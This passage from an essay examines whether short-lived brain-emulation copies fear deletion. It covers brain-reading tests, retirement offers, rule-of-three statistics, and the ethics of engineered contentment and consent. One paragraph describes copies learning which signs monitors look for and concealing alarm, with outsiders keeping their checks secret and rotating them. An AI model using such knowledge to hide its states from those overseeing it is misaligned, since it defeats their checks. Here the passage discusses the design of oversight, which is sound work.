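Engineers could observe the spur's brain directly, whatever she chose to show. They could see whether it was sending signals to speed up her heart, even if the body model didn't respond to them. To recognize her terror, they would need an example of it, perhaps from a copy who had just inhaled simulated carbon dioxide and had no reason to pretend. They could then look for the same pattern at five to six, which should reveal alarm even if the spur was hiding it from others or from herself.

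Quiet dread would be harder to detect. The engineers would have to learn what it looks like from times when the lawyer said she felt it, so they would again be relying on her word. A match in the brain regions that drive flight and panic wouldn't prove she felt terror, since those regions can react without conscious feeling.

Hanson describes another method, in which one emulation reads the surface of another's mind by putting areas of her own brain into the same state as the matching areas of the other's. The lawyer's original would be an ideal reader, because her brain is almost identical to the spur's. She could get some idea of what five to six is like, which her own memory could never give her. But she would read only the surface, and she would still know that she was going to dinner.

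Brain readings would become less reliable once employers used them to choose templates. An employer who rejects every template whose readings show alarm will still keep some whose alarm takes a form the readings miss. It would be safer to choose templates by one method and have outsiders check them by another. The outsiders would need to keep their method secret and change it from time to time, because families of copies would otherwise eventually learn which signs to avoid.

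### An offer to live on

A different kind of test gives the spur a real choice. At five minutes to six, the operator tells her that she can stop as planned or retire and live on, and that nobody who hands out work will learn which she chose. The operator has to mean it, and so has to pay to run every spur who chooses to retire.

A spur who refuses an offer to live on as a slow retiree gives stronger evidence of calm than one who only says she is fine. But she may have refused out of loyalty, because she dislikes the idea of that life, or because she thinks the offer is a test. Accepting doesn't prove that she feared deletion, either. She may accept because she enjoys being alive and has nothing to lose by it, though she would have gone calmly if nobody had asked.

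The operator could learn more by putting a price on the spur's retirement, to be paid by the family from the original's savings, and raising it until she declines. A spur who merely likes being alive should decline at some moderate price, while a terrified one might agree to almost anything. To get a benchmark based on the forgetting view, the operator can ask the lawyer at breakfast what she would pay to keep her memory of an afternoon she was about to forget. If the spur would pay twenty times as much at 5:55, her deletion evidently doesn't seem like forgetting to her. The comparison is rough, because retirement would give her new experiences as well as preserve the old ones.

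The offer could also cause the fear it is supposed to measure. If Noyes was right that people grow calm when they give up hope, a spur who had accepted her deletion might become frightened once she had a way out. Spurs who knew that some of them would get an offer might spend the whole afternoon hoping for it. The operator could make the offer rarely and without warning, but she would then have few results.

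A gentler version uses saved states. Hanson notes that archived copies could help courts establish what an emulation knew and intended. Similarly, the operator could save some spurs at the last step before deletion and restart them later. The operator could then promise to keep them running whatever they say, and ask what the last five minutes were like. Unlike a sedated patient, a restarted spur would remember those minutes. She might still play down her fear to protect the family, but she would no longer be facing deletion while she answered.

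### No terror in 300 spurs

Suppose an operator watches 300 spurs up to their deletion and none of them shows terror. Researchers who study the side effects of drugs often face this kind of result, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of three" that they use. If something happens to none of *n* people, then with 95 percent confidence its true rate is at most about

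3 / *n*

Watching 300 spurs without seeing a terrified one would not rule out the possibility that 1 percent of all spurs are terrified. If 1 percent were, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The true rate may well be lower, or even zero, but with a million deletions a day, a rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 terrified spurs every day.

To show with the same confidence that no more than one deletion a day involved terror, the operator would have to watch three million deletions without seeing any terror. That is only three days' worth, so in principle she could do it by recording every real deletion. The rule applies to subgroups too. If only 50 of the 300 spurs were surgeons, the limit for surgeons is 6 percent.

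*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the operator's test detects only half of the terrified spurs, the limit doubles to 2 percent. If it detects one in ten, the limit is 10 percent.

The rule also assumes that the 300 results are independent, and copies of one template aren't. Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent cases a sample is worth:

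*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of copies from each template, and *ρ* is how similar their results are, from 0 (no more similar than strangers' results) to 1 (identical). If the operator tests ten copies from each of 30 templates and *ρ* is 0.5, her 300 spurs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. If all 300 come from the lawyer and always react alike, they provide only as much information as one spur.

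| No terror seen in 300 spurs | True rate could still be | Terrified spurs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and the test never misses | 1% | 10,000 |
| Independent, and the test misses half | 2% | 20,000 |
| Ten copies each of 30 templates, *ρ* = 0.5 | About 5.5% | 55,000 |
| One template, copies always react alike | No useful limit | Possibly all |

The last row describes a real danger. Suppose the lawyer's spurs are calm if they have finished their contract by six o'clock but panic if they haven't. The operator watches 300 of them on a quiet day, when they all finish early, and sees no fear. Then a batch of very long contracts arrives, and every spur panics. Similarly, S.M.'s fearlessness around snakes didn't predict her panic when she inhaled carbon dioxide.

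So the operator should focus more on varying the test conditions than on adding copies. She would learn far more from 300 different afternoons, with late contracts, bad news and rude clients, than from the same afternoon 300 times. Here the similarity between copies helps her. Once one spur panics over an unfinished contract, she knows to expect it from all of them and can give them more time. But she will find such a reaction only if she thinks to test the conditions that trigger it.

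### Does it matter who made her calm?

If the spurs pass every test and really feel no fear, it is because somebody selected, treated or trained the lawyer, probably to save money. People disagree about how much that kind of calm is worth.

On one view, an emulation's calm about deletion is as good as any other calm, because every temperament has causes that the person didn't choose. Jo Cameron is calm partly because she lacks a stretch of DNA, and nobody thinks that her calm isn't hers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came to exist. They also say that it isn't generally wrong to design an artificial mind to have particular motivations. The philosopher Petersen, whom Bradley and Saad discuss, goes further. He imagines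 a "Person-o-matic" that makes people to order, and argues that it would be permissible to use it to make people who want above all to serve us.

The opposite view is that contentment produced for an employer's benefit deserves no weight. Caplan mentions in a 2016 Econlib post that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and describes emulation as a quicker route to the same result. If a slave came back from the breaker and said he was content, that should not have counted in favour of slavery.

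The best argument for this view is that contentment is normally evidence that things are going well, because it would disappear if they went badly. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company puts Emma through betrayal, bereavement and exclusion, and adjusts her until her goals hardly change under any of them. If an employer adjusted a spur's calm in the same way, she would be calm whether or not the family kept its promises to her, so her calm would not be evidence that it had.

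The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza raise a related objection. They imagine a conscious space probe that joyfully dives into the sun to collect data, and believes it has chosen to. They argue that if the data were trivial, the probe would lack self-respect, and so making it would be wrong. Reviewing a liability clause is also a fairly trivial reason for a spur to end. But on the forgetting view, the spur gives up only an afternoon.

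The two views are fairly easy to reconcile, because calm can be evidence for two different claims. One is that the spur isn't suffering. If she feels no distress, it doesn't matter to this claim whether a gene, a drug or an employer made her calm. The other is that her agreement makes it acceptable to delete her. Here the cause matters a great deal, since the people who profit from her agreement arranged for her to give it. Bostrom and Shulman treat these claims separately. They advise against making minds that will probably be unhappy, even minds that would endorse having been made. They also warn that informed consent isn't a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant person can make a vast number of copies of herself. The second case doesn't require editing anyone's mind. An employer could find someone who was naturally calm and copy her a billion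 times. Each copy would agree sincerely, but all of them together would still express only one person's opinion.

An emulation's human origin makes designed calm harder to defend in some ways. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by Shulman and Bostrom, gives two reasons why shaping an artificial mind's preferences might be less objectionable than engineering a child's. Its programmers may have no obvious default to leave alone, so they have to choose something. They might also be able to build a more unified mind, whereas an engineered child might keep deeper inclinations that remain "suppressed and thwarted". Neither reason applies well to a spur. Her default is the lawyer as she was when scanned, and the old fear may survive in her human brain beneath the calm.

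But the lawyer's origin also solves a problem that Bradley and Saad raise about Emma. Emma cannot consent to the process that produces her consent, because it starts before she can give any. The lawyer was an adult with her own opinions before anyone treated her, so she can agree or refuse in advance. Bradley and Saad would still want unusually strong evidence that she understood, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger, because the treatment mainly benefits other people.

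The lawyer's later consent is more doubtful, because she may agree to a second treatment partly because the first made her more relaxed about her spurs. A copy family could check this by restarting her from a file saved before any treatment, showing her what her spurs' afternoons are now like, and asking whether she approves. If she were appalled, the later spurs' contentment would be a poor reason to carry on. The family should promise to keep her running before it asks, since otherwise she too would be a short-lived copy with her own deletion to worry about.
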